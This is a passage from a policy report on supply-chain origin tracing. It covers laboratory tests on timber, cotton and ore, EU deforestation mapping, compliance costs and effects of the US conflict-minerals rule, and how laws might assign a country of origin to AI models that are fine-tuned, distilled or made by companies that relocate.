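The laboratory and paper checks may differ because a company that launders wood wouldn't record a Russian supplier. Some of the Russian birch may also be legal. FSC found wood that companies had bought before April 2022 and sold later, which FSC permits. Isotopes show where a tree grew but not when someone bought the wood, so they can't separate old stock from smuggled stock, though a Polish label would be false on either.

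### DNA and the chemistry of ore

DNA tests are best at identifying a species or variety. A laboratory extracts DNA from the wood or fiber and compares selected stretches with reference samples. This can show that a table sold as oak is made of another wood, or that a "Pima" shirt contains ordinary upland cotton. Such mislabeling is common. WRI's *Buyer Beware* describes a study in which specialists examined the cell structure of wood products and found 62% mislabeled. Only a handful of people in the world can identify wood this way, so DNA testing could greatly increase testing capacity. DNA testing is harder once heat, glue or bleach has damaged the DNA.

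DNA is less closely linked to place than isotopes are. Wild trees in different regions often differ genetically, so a British project, *Verifying the declared country of origin of timber*, combined DNA with isotopes. But farmers in Texas and Xinjiang can plant the same variety of cotton, and their crops will then have the same DNA but different isotopes.

Ore has a chemical fingerprint. Grains of coltan vary in their trace elements, their ratio of tantalum to the related metal niobium, and the other minerals found with them. Germany's geological survey developed a test that compares individual grains with samples from known mines. Because each grain keeps its own composition, the test can sometimes show that a bag contains ore from two deposits, whereas a test of blended yarn gives only an average.

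Much of the coltan in Rwanda and eastern Congo formed in the same geological belt about a billion years ago, so the test has to pick up fairly small differences. It also needs up-to-date samples from many mines, and collectors can't easily visit mines that a rebel group controls.

Smelting largely destroys this fingerprint because it removes the impurities that distinguish the grains, so a phone maker can't identify the mine from a finished capacitor. Silicon for solar panels poses a similar problem because factories remove almost all of its impurities. Chemical tests therefore probably did little to settle the solar cases that dominated CBP's detentions by value.

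### Laying farm plots over a forest map

The European Commission's research center has published a map to help companies check plots under the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR). It divides the world's land into 10-meter squares and marks each as forest or not forest in 2020, the law's cutoff year. A company can lay its suppliers' plots over the map and, if a plot overlaps with forest, check later satellite images for signs of clearing.

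The map is hard to make because the law's definition of forest depends on how people use the land. Forest means more than half a hectare of trees that are, or can grow to be, over 5 meters tall, with a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. This excludes cocoa plantations, however tall their trees, but includes logged forest that is due to grow back. In *GFC2020*, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) describe combining 35 existing datasets to build the map's second version. They started with everything that looked like tree cover, added some felled or burned forest, and removed areas that appeared to be farms, towns or low scrub.

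Experts checked the forest map against detailed images of 21,752 places. The map was right about 91% of the time. About 18% of the area it marked as forest was not forest, and this error reached almost 25% in Africa. The map missed about 8% of the real forest overall and 25% in Oceania.

Many of the forest map's mistakes involve tree crops. In selected regions, it marked as forest 31% of the area that separate crop maps show as rubber and 6% of the area they show as cocoa. Coffee and cocoa grown under taller trees are especially hard to identify because satellite images mainly show the canopy above them.

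A farmer with an old, legal plot of shaded coffee may therefore have to prove that it was already a farm in 2020, perhaps with dated photographs. The opposite error is worse for enforcement. If the map missed a patch of forest that someone cut down in 2022, the plot will wrongly appear free of deforestation.

A third version of the map came out in November 2025, and Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* that it is more accurate. A plot that overlaps forest on the map isn't automatically illegal. Companies don't have to use this map and can choose others, but *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* reviewed 21 public maps and found only eight suitable, and most fell short of the EUDR's full requirements.

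Even a perfect map shows only the land, so inspectors can't use it to catch a trader who gives a legal plantation's coordinates for coffee grown on the cleared plot next door. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) confirms that one due diligence statement may cover several shipments, so an inspector can't assume each container has its own list of plots.

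Isotope tests on the coffee can't show which of the two plots it came from. The plots get the same rain and probably have similar soil, and the timber test was typically off by about 200 kilometers. Satellite images can distinguish the plots, but they don't show which one produced the coffee.

### Why the tests need documents

Laboratory tests catch more false claims of origin when importers have to state the origin precisely. In the timber trials, the test rejected 60% of false claims when the importer had to name an area of roughly 28 by 16 kilometers, compared with 40% when the importer had to name only a country. For Russian wood, the share rose from 59% to 82%. The test also rejected about 10% of true claims instead of 4%, so honest importers would need a way to respond. The plot coordinates in an EUDR statement give inspectors a claim precise enough to test.

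Companies also need documents to connect a sample to a shipment. Some clothing companies test yarn at the mill, but the mill may use different yarn for the actual order. CBP official Eric Choy told Reuters that testing was "not a silver bullet" for this reason, and officials said an isotope test alone wouldn't be enough to release a detained shipment.

A test can't show how workers were treated, because cotton picked by forced workers has the same isotopes as cotton picked by free workers in the next field. The Uyghur Act presumes that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor, so a test only has to show that they came from there. For forced labor on a single farm elsewhere, investigators still need witnesses and wage records.

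Testing is most likely to deter fraud when a false document can lead to a test and a failed test can lead to a penalty. In Belgium, authorities seized a large volume of plywood in an investigation into illegal Russian imports. ENFORCE's *Origin detection of illegal Russian timber imports* (2024) describes how its laboratory service and World Forest ID's library supplied important evidence. Ikea has used the library to vet suppliers, according to Lesprom's *Nonprofit combats illegal timber in EU with wood chemical signatures*. A supplier that expects such checks needs documents that are consistent with the test results as well as with each other.

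All these laboratory tests depend on origin leaving a trace that survives processing. The country where an AI model was trained probably leaves none. The same training run would produce essentially the same weights in Singapore as in Shenzhen, because local water and soil don't affect them. At best, a test could identify the model's family, much as a DNA test would. Someone would still need records to establish which company trained the model and where.

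## What tracing has cost and what it has achieved

Laboratory tests depend on records, and keeping those records costs money. Companies spent roughly $700 million complying with the conflict-minerals rule in its first year, far less than the government or industry had forecast. But the rule hasn't reduced violence in eastern Congo, and miners there probably lost a larger share of their income to it than any electronics company did.

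### Forecasts and spending under the minerals rule

The SEC first estimated that the rule would cost $71.2 million. The National Association of Manufacturers told the SEC that it would cost American industry $9 billion to $16 billion. Tulane University submitted a forecast of $7.93 billion, prepared by a first-year doctoral student. In the final rule of 2012, the SEC put the cost at $3 billion to $4 billion for the first year and $207 million to $609 million a year after that.

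Schwartz and Nelson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, took these forecasts apart and found little evidence behind them. To reach $16 billion, NAM took the average cost of an EU law that restricts toxic materials in electronics, $2.64 million per company, and multiplied it by 5,994 companies. But the EU law keeps products off the market, whereas the SEC rule only requires reports. NAM's lower figure came from a separate model, which assumed, for example, that every company would spend two hours revising its contract with each of 2,000 suppliers, at $50 an hour:

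5,994 × 2,000 × 2 × $50 = $1.2 billion.

The SEC combined the NAM and Tulane cost models and replaced some of their numbers with its own guesses. It cut NAM's estimate of 2,000 suppliers to 1,060, about halfway to the 163 that an electronics industry survey had found. Its cost estimate also kept $1.39 billion for audits of small suppliers, although the rule didn't require those audits.

In June 2014, just after the first filings, Tulane researchers asked companies what they had spent. About 1,300 companies had filed, and 112 answered. From those answers, the researchers estimated a total of $709.7 million, or $545,962 per company, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*. Staff time accounted for $421 million, IT for $138 million, and independent audits for only $650,000. Posner (2015) puts the staff time at six million hours, but dates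 the spending to the second year of filings.

The survey is weak evidence, because only 9% of the companies replied and they had a reason to exaggerate. Schwartz and Nelson still think the rule probably cost much less than the SEC expected. The main reason seems to be that far fewer companies had to file. If all 5,994 companies the SEC expected to file had spent $545,962 each, the total would have been about $3.3 billion, well within the SEC's range. The SEC doesn't seem to have overestimated the cost per filer, since its forecast allowed about $300,000 to $460,000 per company, excluding suppliers' costs, which the survey didn't count either. A forecast for an AI rule could go wrong in the same way, since the number of companies affected would depend heavily on whether the rule covered only companies with models inside their products or every company that used a chatbot.

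Companies also saved money by doing little beyond sending out the standard questionnaire and checking smelters against the public list, according to Schwartz and Nelson. Costs fell further once companies had their systems in place. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) puts the costs at €30,000 to €70,000 a year per company, or €30 million to €70 million a year for the roughly 1,000 companies filing. Companies closest to the raw materials bore most of the costs, while those that could file the simplified report had no measurable increase.

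### How the EU cut its estimate by three-quarters

In May 2026 the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) would cost companies €2.0 billion a year, down from €8.1 billion under the 2023 version. The Commission forecast both figures by multiplying the number of companies of each type by an assumed yearly cost. It assumed €10,000 for an importer, from the middle of a range of €1,000 to €15,000, or half as much if the goods came from low-risk countries. It assumed €500 for a small farmer or forester.

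Each simplification then reduced either the number of companies or the cost per company. The estimate includes some product changes that were still in draft in May.

| Change | Effect in the Commission's model |
|---|---|
| One statement can cover a year's shipments | Cost per company falls 10.7% |
| The EU rates more countries as low-risk | 51% of importers pay the half rate, up from 20% |
| Small producers in low-risk countries file a single declaration | Their cost falls 95% |
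| Companies further down the chain no longer file statements | Their cost falls at least 95% |
| The product list changes (for example, leather and books come out and soluble coffee goes in) | Importers fall from 352,000 to 275,000 |
| Waste, used goods, packaging and samples become exempt | Cost falls 6.8% |

The 10.7% comes from assuming that reporting makes up about 11% of a company's costs and that an average company handles 42 shipments a year. Filing one statement instead of 42 then saves almost all of the 11%. The 95% saving for small producers is based on the assumption that they will update their declaration only once every 20 years.

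Importers' costs, calculated from the Commission's figures, fall from about €3.2 billion a year before the changes to €1.7 billion after them. Roughly three-quarters of the total saving therefore goes to farmers, foresters and companies further down the chain. Importers still do most of the tracing. The €1.7 billion figure assumes that each importer pays €10,000, and at €15,000 each the total would be about €2.6 billion.

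The estimate leaves out one-off costs such as new IT systems and staff training. That omission is large if spending follows the same pattern as under the minerals rule, where most of it came at the start. Companies that prepared for the EUDR's earlier deadlines have already spent some of this money and won't get it back.

Some of the savings also make the rules harder to enforce. In an April 2026 policy brief for the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, Metodi Sotirov warned that weakening the rules further could undermine progress in protecting forests. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that receives no reference number from its supplier can assume in good faith that the supplier wasn't the importer, and doesn't have to ask. An inspector trying to trace a bad shipment forward could lose track of it at the first sale.

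Importers of bulk goods may also list more plots than supplied a shipment, which is practical for a trader whose silo holds soybeans from hundreds of farms. But this weakens the desk check that compares plot area with shipment volume, because a few extra plots can make almost any volume look plausible.

### The cost of tracing one shipment

If an importer spends €10,000 a year, as the Commission assumes, and has 42 shipments, the cost is about €238 per shipment. That is 0.24% of the value of a €100,000 container of coffee, but almost 5% of a €5,000 consignment.

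The cost also depends on the number of suppliers. Suppose that €4,000 of the €10,000 goes to fixed costs such as software, and the other €6,000 to checking 300 farms at €20 each. The same importer would pay less if it bought from one large estate, and far more if it bought from 3,000 small farms.

| Farms to check | Yearly cost | Cost per shipment | Share of a €100,000 shipment | Share of a €5,000 shipment |
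|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,020 | €96 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 300 | €10,000 | €238 | 0.24% | 4.8% |
| 3,000 | €64,000 | €1,524 | 1.5% | 30% |

The €20 figure is invented, and mapping a remote farm could cost much more. But any realistic figure would give importers a reason to buy from a few large estates rather than thousands of smallholders, even if the smallholders had never cleared forest. The EU's simplified declaration does little to change this, because it helps only producers that export their goods or put them on the EU market themselves. If a farmer sells cocoa to a local trader, the importer still needs the farm's location.

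Tracing an AI model could be very cheap by this measure. If a camera maker spent €10,000 tracing a model and then put it in a million cameras, the cost would be one cent per camera. A web service that switched to a different model every week would spread the cost of each check over much less use.

### Small companies and detained goods

Small companies spend less on compliance in total, but more relative to their sales. Companies with revenues under $100 million spent an average of $190,333 in the Tulane survey, according to MSCI's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014). That is about 0.4% of sales for a company with $50 million in revenue. The overall average of $545,962 is about 0.005% of sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

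The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act also adds the cost of delay, because importers have to wait while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reviews their documents. They pay for this delay even if CBP eventually releases the goods, as it did with about $2.5 billion of solar and other semiconductor products. If those goods had waited 90 days on average, and the importers were paying 8% interest on the money tied up in them, financing alone would have cost about $50 million, or 2% of the goods' value. Storage, legal fees and lost sales would add to that. Small importers are more exposed than large ones that can spread the risk over hundreds of containers, because a small importer may have all its stock in one container that CBP stops.

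### Where Congo's minerals went

Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbors fell by 76% after the Dodd-Frank Act, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin. They compare the effect to a 25% increase in tariffs. Exports to countries other than the United States fell too, because smelters there wanted to keep customers that sold to American companies. The price miners received at the mine fell by about 16%.

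Some of the trade moved to what Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin call legal havens, places whose laws make it hard to find out who owns a company or what it trades. The share of the region's exports going to these havens rose by 15.7 percentage points. The havens then concentrated their exports on countries where many suppliers of American companies operate, which suggests that some of the minerals still ended up in American products. The rule also lowered the prices traders paid in Congo, which made trading through the havens more profitable.

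The size of the diversion is less clear. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin put it at about 24%, but describe this in one place as a share of the fall in exports and in another as a share of the trade, which are different quantities. They also rely on trade patterns rather than tracking individual shipments, so legitimate changes in where smelters buy and sell could explain part of the apparent diversion.

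The destination of Congo's tin exports also changed. China was a major buyer until 2012, when the SEC adopted its rule. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (Nagamori and Nishimura, 2025) found that almost all recorded exports then went to Malaysia, where smelters took part in the certification program. Malaysia remained dominant for two years after the SEC relaxed enforcement in 2017. China became a major buyer again only after May 2019, when the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and, according to the paper, Chinese manufacturers rushed to secure tin for solder.

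Nagamori and Nishimura conclude that the rule made Congo a captive supplier whose buyers responded to certification instead of price. They lacked reliable prices for most of the period, so they estimated buyers' response to price from changes in exchange rates. Before the rule, a 1% rise in price appears to have cut demand by about 27%. They detected no response while the SEC was enforcing the rule, and a response of about 3.5% after May 2019. The 27% estimate comes from only 17 observations and is too large to be very believable. The shift to Malaysia is much better evidence, but it too is measured only in recorded trade, which wouldn't include Congolese tin that smugglers sold as Rwandan.

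### Infant deaths near the mines

Before 2010, hundreds of thousands of people in eastern Congo dug for minerals with hand tools, and many more depended on their income. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied what happened to their children when buyers withdrew. They used a 2013 household survey in which mothers reported their children's births and deaths. They looked at villages within 20 kilometers of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the area the US government had mapped as the conflict zone.

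They compared the change in infant deaths in these villages after July 2010 with the change in two other groups of villages. One group was near the same kinds of mines but outside the conflict zone, which helps to separate the law's effect from that of changes in world mineral prices. The other was inside the zone but far from such mines, which helps to account for fighting or disease that affected the whole zone. Before the law, infant deaths had followed similar trends in all three groups.

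Parker and colleagues estimate that the law raised infant deaths near the mines from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase of 143%. Deaths also rose near mines that no armed group had controlled, but not near gold mines, where buyers had not in effect stopped buying. The researchers found signs that families were getting fewer health goods, such as the bed nets that protect against malaria. They calculate that the law would have had to prevent 116 violent incidents near a village during an infant's first year to offset the extra deaths. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the study lived near that many.

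The estimated effect is surprisingly large, and it relies partly on mothers' memories. The gold comparison makes it more convincing, because most other explanations would apply to gold-mining villages too. A bigger problem is that the cause is uncertain. Congo's government banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and a coalition of electronics companies then stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their ore hadn't financed the conflict. Parker and colleagues treat both as responses to the American law. That seems reasonable for the companies' boycott, but the government might have banned mining even without the law.

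The study's data end in 2013, before any company had filed a report. It therefore measures the effects of a boycott that began before most buyers could tell a militia's tin from anyone else's, and doesn't show that tracing itself causes harm. Good tracing might have let mines with no ties to militias keep their customers. An AI rule could cause a milder version of the same problem if it took effect before developers could prove where they had trained their models, because cautious buyers might drop every developer from a suspect country.

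### Whether the violence fell

In October 2024, GAO reported that it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced the likelihood or number of violent events in eastern Congo. It used data on battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022 to compare areas exposed to the rule with other areas, and used statistical models to account for influences such as mineral prices.

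The number of violent events in eight neighboring countries didn't change in response to the rule either. GAO estimated what would have happened there without the rule by using a synthetic control, which combines data from similar countries.

GAO also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence, particularly around small, informal gold mines. One likely reason is that armed groups had more to gain by fighting over gold, the hardest of the four metals to trace. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that didn't materially change the results.

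Other researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. *Good Intentions Gone Bad* compares changes in conflict in Congo and all its neighbors with changes elsewhere and finds no reduction across the covered countries as a whole. It also argues that earlier studies may have understated the harm inside Congo because they compared places within the country. If a militia left a tin mine and attacked a village in the comparison group, the rule would have affected both places, and the measured difference between them would be too small.

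*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* reports that conflict instead decreased after the rule took effect, and that demand rose for metal from certified smelters. Both results might be right if violence fell around some tin and tantalum mines and rose around gold mines. A study's result would then depend on the places and years it compared. GAO's conclusion is more convincing, at least for the claim that the rule didn't bring peace to the region as a whole, because GAO used a long data series and ran separate tests for Congo and its neighbors.

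### What companies and governments learned

The minerals rule did better at revealing who was in the supply chain. Companies identified 1,041 smelters and refiners in the first years of reporting, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, compared with about 180 that the OECD or US authorities had publicly identified before. *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the average share of conflict-free smelters in companies' supply chains rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. "Conflict-free" presumably means that a smelter had passed an audit, and the audits later missed the coltan from Rubaya.

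The EUDR may have a similar effect on farm records. The European Commission cites a count of more than 60 government programs linked to the regulation in at least 25 producer countries. Ghana is mapping thousands of cocoa farms and linking farmers' registrations to export data. Ethiopia tracks coffee digitally from farm to export, and Brazil combines farm registers with environmental data to check whether farms comply with its forest laws. The Commission has an interest in presenting the regulation as a success, and a count of programs doesn't show how accurate their records are or whether the programs have saved any forest.

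The Commission also estimates that the regulation will bring environmental benefits worth about €7 billion a year. It values 208,000 hectares of forest at €10,000 each and 49 million tons of greenhouse gases at €100 a ton. This calculation treats all the deforestation linked to the covered goods as avoided, which is very optimistic. Suppose an exporter has 60 tonnes of coffee from old farms and 40 from newly cleared land, and used to sell a mixture to Europe. It can now send the 60 tonnes to Europe and the rest to countries that don't require proof of where coffee was grown. The coffee sold in Europe would then comply with the regulation without any reduction in deforestation.

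The new farm registers could still help smallholders. An importer that has to map 3,000 small farms itself will be tempted to buy from one estate instead. If a government or cooperative maps the farms once and lets every buyer use the results, importers can share the cost and have less reason to stop buying from smallholders. Honduras has already shipped fully traceable coffee to the EU using an open digital system that includes small farmers.

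## Which country an AI model comes from

A cocoa farm's coordinates place it in one country, but an AI model may be developed in one country, trained on computers in a second, derived from a model made in a third and hosted in a fourth. A law that restricts AI by country has to define which of these counts, and the choice can decide whether a product is legal.

### Five tests applied to one camera

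Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in China and publishes the weights. An American company downloads them and fine-tunes the model in the United States to describe images from a security camera. It runs the finished model on servers in Ireland. A factory in Malaysia makes the camera, and a shop in France sells it. The camera sends its images to the servers in Ireland.

| Test | What decides the model's country | Result for the camera | Main purpose |
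|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | The headquarters of the company that trained the model | China or the United States, depending on which company counts as the developer | Sanctions |
| Ownership and control | Who owns the company in charge of the model and can give it orders | The United States, if the American company has no foreign parent | Sanctions and data security |
| Place of training | The location of the training computers | China for the base, the United States for the fine-tuning | Safety oversight |
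| Origin of the base model | The country of the original ancestor | China | Guarding against built-in flaws |
| Place of hosting | The location of the servers that run the model | Ireland | Data security |

Malaysia appears nowhere in the results, although it is probably the only country on the camera's label.

Hosting matters for data security because whoever runs the servers can see the pictures. A 2025 congressional report accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through its own infrastructure, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A copy of DeepSeek's weights on someone else's server doesn't use that infrastructure. Two House committees accepted in November 2026 that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But the 2025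 report also accused DeepSeek of slanting its answers to fit Chinese propaganda. If developers trained that slant into the weights, a copy hosted in Ireland would have it too.

The place of training matters for safety oversight because a government can most easily inspect data centers on its own territory. Trager and colleagues use the place of training to determine a model's origin for their import ban. The House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race* proposes training all frontier models in the United States to keep their weights under American jurisdiction.

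Developers can rent computers abroad, however, so a Chinese company working from Beijing could produce a model that counts as Malaysian. A US export rule from November 2026 addresses a similar problem by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule combines a seat test with an ownership test, covering companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

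Sanctions target a company or government, so they also need a test of where a company is based or who controls it. They have less effect on free models, because there may be no payment to block. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. That could change, since some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the investigators' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

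### An attempt to define "American AI"

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, drafted a contract clause restricting where contractors' AI could come from. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned any AI component that a non-US entity had manufactured, developed or controlled.

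Our camera's model would fail the requirement because of its Chinese base, and an American model could fail it because of one component from a Canadian university. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argued that the requirement had no workable definition, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft didn't explain when a system counted as developed and produced in the United States. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, wanted GSA to exclude AI embedded in ordinary commercial tools.

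GSA published a much looser redraft in June. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, would be allowed if they posed no security or control risk (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The redraft also distinguishes the model's developer from the companies that host, adapt and sell it. It would bar any foreign government from controlling the model or having the power to compel disclosure of US government data, and would bar adversary governments from developing or running the model (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause*, 2026).

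Under these definitions, the Chinese company is still the developer of the camera's model, because it trained the underlying model and the American company only adapted it. A contractor would find it hard to justify calling the underlying model an incidental open-source component, since it supplied almost everything the camera's model can do.

The redraft also expects contractors to pass duties on to the model's developer by contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called this unworkable for open-weight developers. A company that downloads Qwen for free has no negotiated contract with Alibaba that could include such duties.

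### US customs rulings on software

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) already rules on where software comes from, mainly for government purchasing. Under the substantial transformation test it uses, software originates in the last country where it became a new article.

In a 2012 ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) treated the "software build" as the step that determines a program's country of origin. In this step, a computer compiles source code, which people can read, into object code that a machine can run. According to Steptoe, CBP reasoned that programmers create only components, because source code cannot be run as it stands. Faegre Drinker's *CBP Issues Guidance on Country of Origin* traces this reasoning to *Data General v. United States*, a 1982 case in which a court held that programming a memory chip gave the chip its "essence".

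CBP has kept to this approach. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Software*, CBP found in 2025 that Unifyia's login software was American because the company compiled it in the United States, even though its team in India had written source code for it. In an earlier case, programming the source code made up 25 percent of the work. Developers in China did 20 of those 25 percentage points, and a team in the United States did the build (CBP, on the software company AvePoint).

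The step that decides the country of origin can take very little work. CBP describes Unifyia's system as compiling the code automatically. In another CBP ruling, a company planned to download its finished source code to computers in Virginia and compile it there. This may be acceptable in a rule about purchasing preferences, but a security rule this easy to satisfy would keep very little out.

For AI, training seems the closest equivalent of the build, because it turns a file of random numbers into a working model. The camera's model would then be Chinese, since the base model already worked when the American company downloaded it. The company could reply that fine-tuning had turned a general model into a new article with a different use. Engineers also convert finished models into formats that suit particular chips, and often call this compiling. If customs officers accepted that as a build,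 a company could change a model's country of origin from China to the United States in minutes.

Software can sometimes change the origin of the device it runs on. CBP decided that downloading an operating system did not change where a laptop came from, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Downloading an Operating System Does Not Substantially Transform Laptops* (2015). But CBP treated some network switches as American because they could not work as network devices without their American software, according to FreightWaves' *CBP determines country of origin for Ethernet devices*. The camera can still take pictures without its AI model, so it would probably remain Malaysian. A "Made in Malaysia" label would then be correct but include no information about the AI.

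### Export controls that follow technology abroad

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, lets the United States apply export controls to a good that a foreign company makes in a foreign factory if the good is the direct product of controlled American technology. The rule also covers goods from a factory whose essential equipment came from that technology. Some versions cover only sensitive products, but the version for listed companies such as Huawei covers almost anything.

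Seagate, for example, used machines in Singapore to coat the disks in its hard drives. The drives were not on the list of sensitive goods, but the machines were a product of controlled American technology, so Seagate needed a license to sell the drives to Huawei. The US government brought an enforcement action against Seagate for selling them without one.

An AI rule on this pattern would cover every model derived from a Chinese one, however many companies had worked on it since. If it went as far as the Seagate case, it would also cover products that contain no AI but were designed with a Chinese model's help, such as the wooden chair that the broad wording of Trager and colleagues' ban would cover. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce than the Seagate rule, because a designer may have used the model only briefly and kept no record, whereas a factory machine can be traced through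 its serial number and seller.

The United States also has a minimum-content rule, which generally exempts a foreign-made good from these controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. A similar rule could exempt products with only a trace of foreign AI, but value is a poor measure for models. The base model is free, so at market prices the camera's model would be 0% Chinese. Counting the changed weights would be no better, because fine-tuning can alter every weight slightly, which would make the model 100% American.

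### How much fine-tuning should change a model's origin

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if, according to Freshfields, the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission assumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it.

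Very few companies will reach that threshold. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the Chinese company trained its base model on 30 trillion word fragments, the American company would have to fine-tune it on about 10 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it to describe what a camera sees might take no more than 100 million, which is 100,000 times fewer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

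The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer trains its model further, the result still counts as the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model is responsible only for its modification. When another company builds a model into a product for the EU market, the original developer keeps its duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Chinese developer of the camera's model could therefore still have duties in France.

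A one-third threshold would work fairly well against companies that want to disguise a model's origin with little compute. But the EU designed it to assign duties, and parts of it would work badly in a rule about nationality. If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure, which for most general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations. Suppose the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that knew this would need 2 × 10²⁴ to cross the threshold, while a company that didn't would need about 3.3 × 10²², a sixtieth as much. This is cautious in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings duties, but in an origin rule it would make it easier for a company that didn't know the original compute to get a Chinese model counted as American.

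Legislators would also have to decide whether to add up the compute used in successive modifications. Three companies could each modify the model in turn, using 20% of the original compute, and none would cross the threshold alone.

Compute is also only a rough guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a user can strip the safeguards from an advanced open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. That is a big change in behavior for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. Conversely, a company could use a lot of compute to train a model on medical texts without affecting a flaw in how it writes code.

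A model should therefore probably keep its original developer's country as an origin, however much another company fine-tunes it. Above some threshold of fine-tuning, the law could add the modifier's country, much as the EU can hold each company responsible for its own part.

### Whether distillation passes on origin

Distillation is harder to classify because no weights pass between the models. An American lawmaker might want an American model trained on Qwen's answers to count as Chinese. But the same rule would have the awkward result of classifying Chinese models as American if they were trained on an American model's answers.

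The House Homeland Security Committee says in its report that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. The White House had alleged "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. If a distilled model took on the origin of the model it was copied from, those Chinese models would be partly American, and an importer could cite the alleged theft to defend them.

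A law could avoid this by banning any model with a Chinese ancestor, whatever its other ancestors were. Accidental distillation would still be a problem. The web is full of AI-written text, so a developer that trains on web pages will unknowingly take in some of Qwen's answers. Almost every new model might then have a Chinese ancestor.

Rules could still require developers to declare deliberate, large-scale distillation, because some of the first model's behaviors and errors may carry over to the second. But the second model's developer chose the data and did its own training, so it makes more sense to treat that developer's country as the origin.

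### Developers that move to another country

Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), started in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and dismantled its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta bought the company for about $2 billion that December.

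On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the companies to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the order as a one-line statement. In August, Manus announced that it would return to operating independently (Zhang, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*).

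Manus became Singaporean in 2025 by the seat test, and it was American by ownership from December until the sale fell through. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which might make it Chinese again. An AI product could therefore change nationality three times without anyone retraining a model.

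The law firm O'Melveny notes that the Chinese order referred to the Manus "project" and named no particular legal entity. It takes this as a sign that China focused on the technology and people that had come from China rather than on the corporate paperwork. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said more bluntly that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*).

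The Manus case is good evidence that a government can keep real power over a company that has moved away, which a seat test would miss. It is weaker evidence about security, because blocking a sale is different from ordering a company to alter a model or hand over users' data, and the order does not show that China could have done either.

Fortune (2026) expects some Chinese founders to respond by founding their companies abroad. A rule based on where a company was founded would then miss them too. Investigators would have to check who the investors are and where the engineers work, which is much harder to learn from a company register.

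An origin rule would also need to specify the date on which the developer's country is determined. The best choice is probably the date the developer finished training the model, because later restructuring can't affect it. If a company publishes weights from Beijing and reincorporates in Singapore a year later, the weights don't change. For a hosted service, though, the current owner matters more, because it can still change the model or read the data users send.

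### Lineage or control

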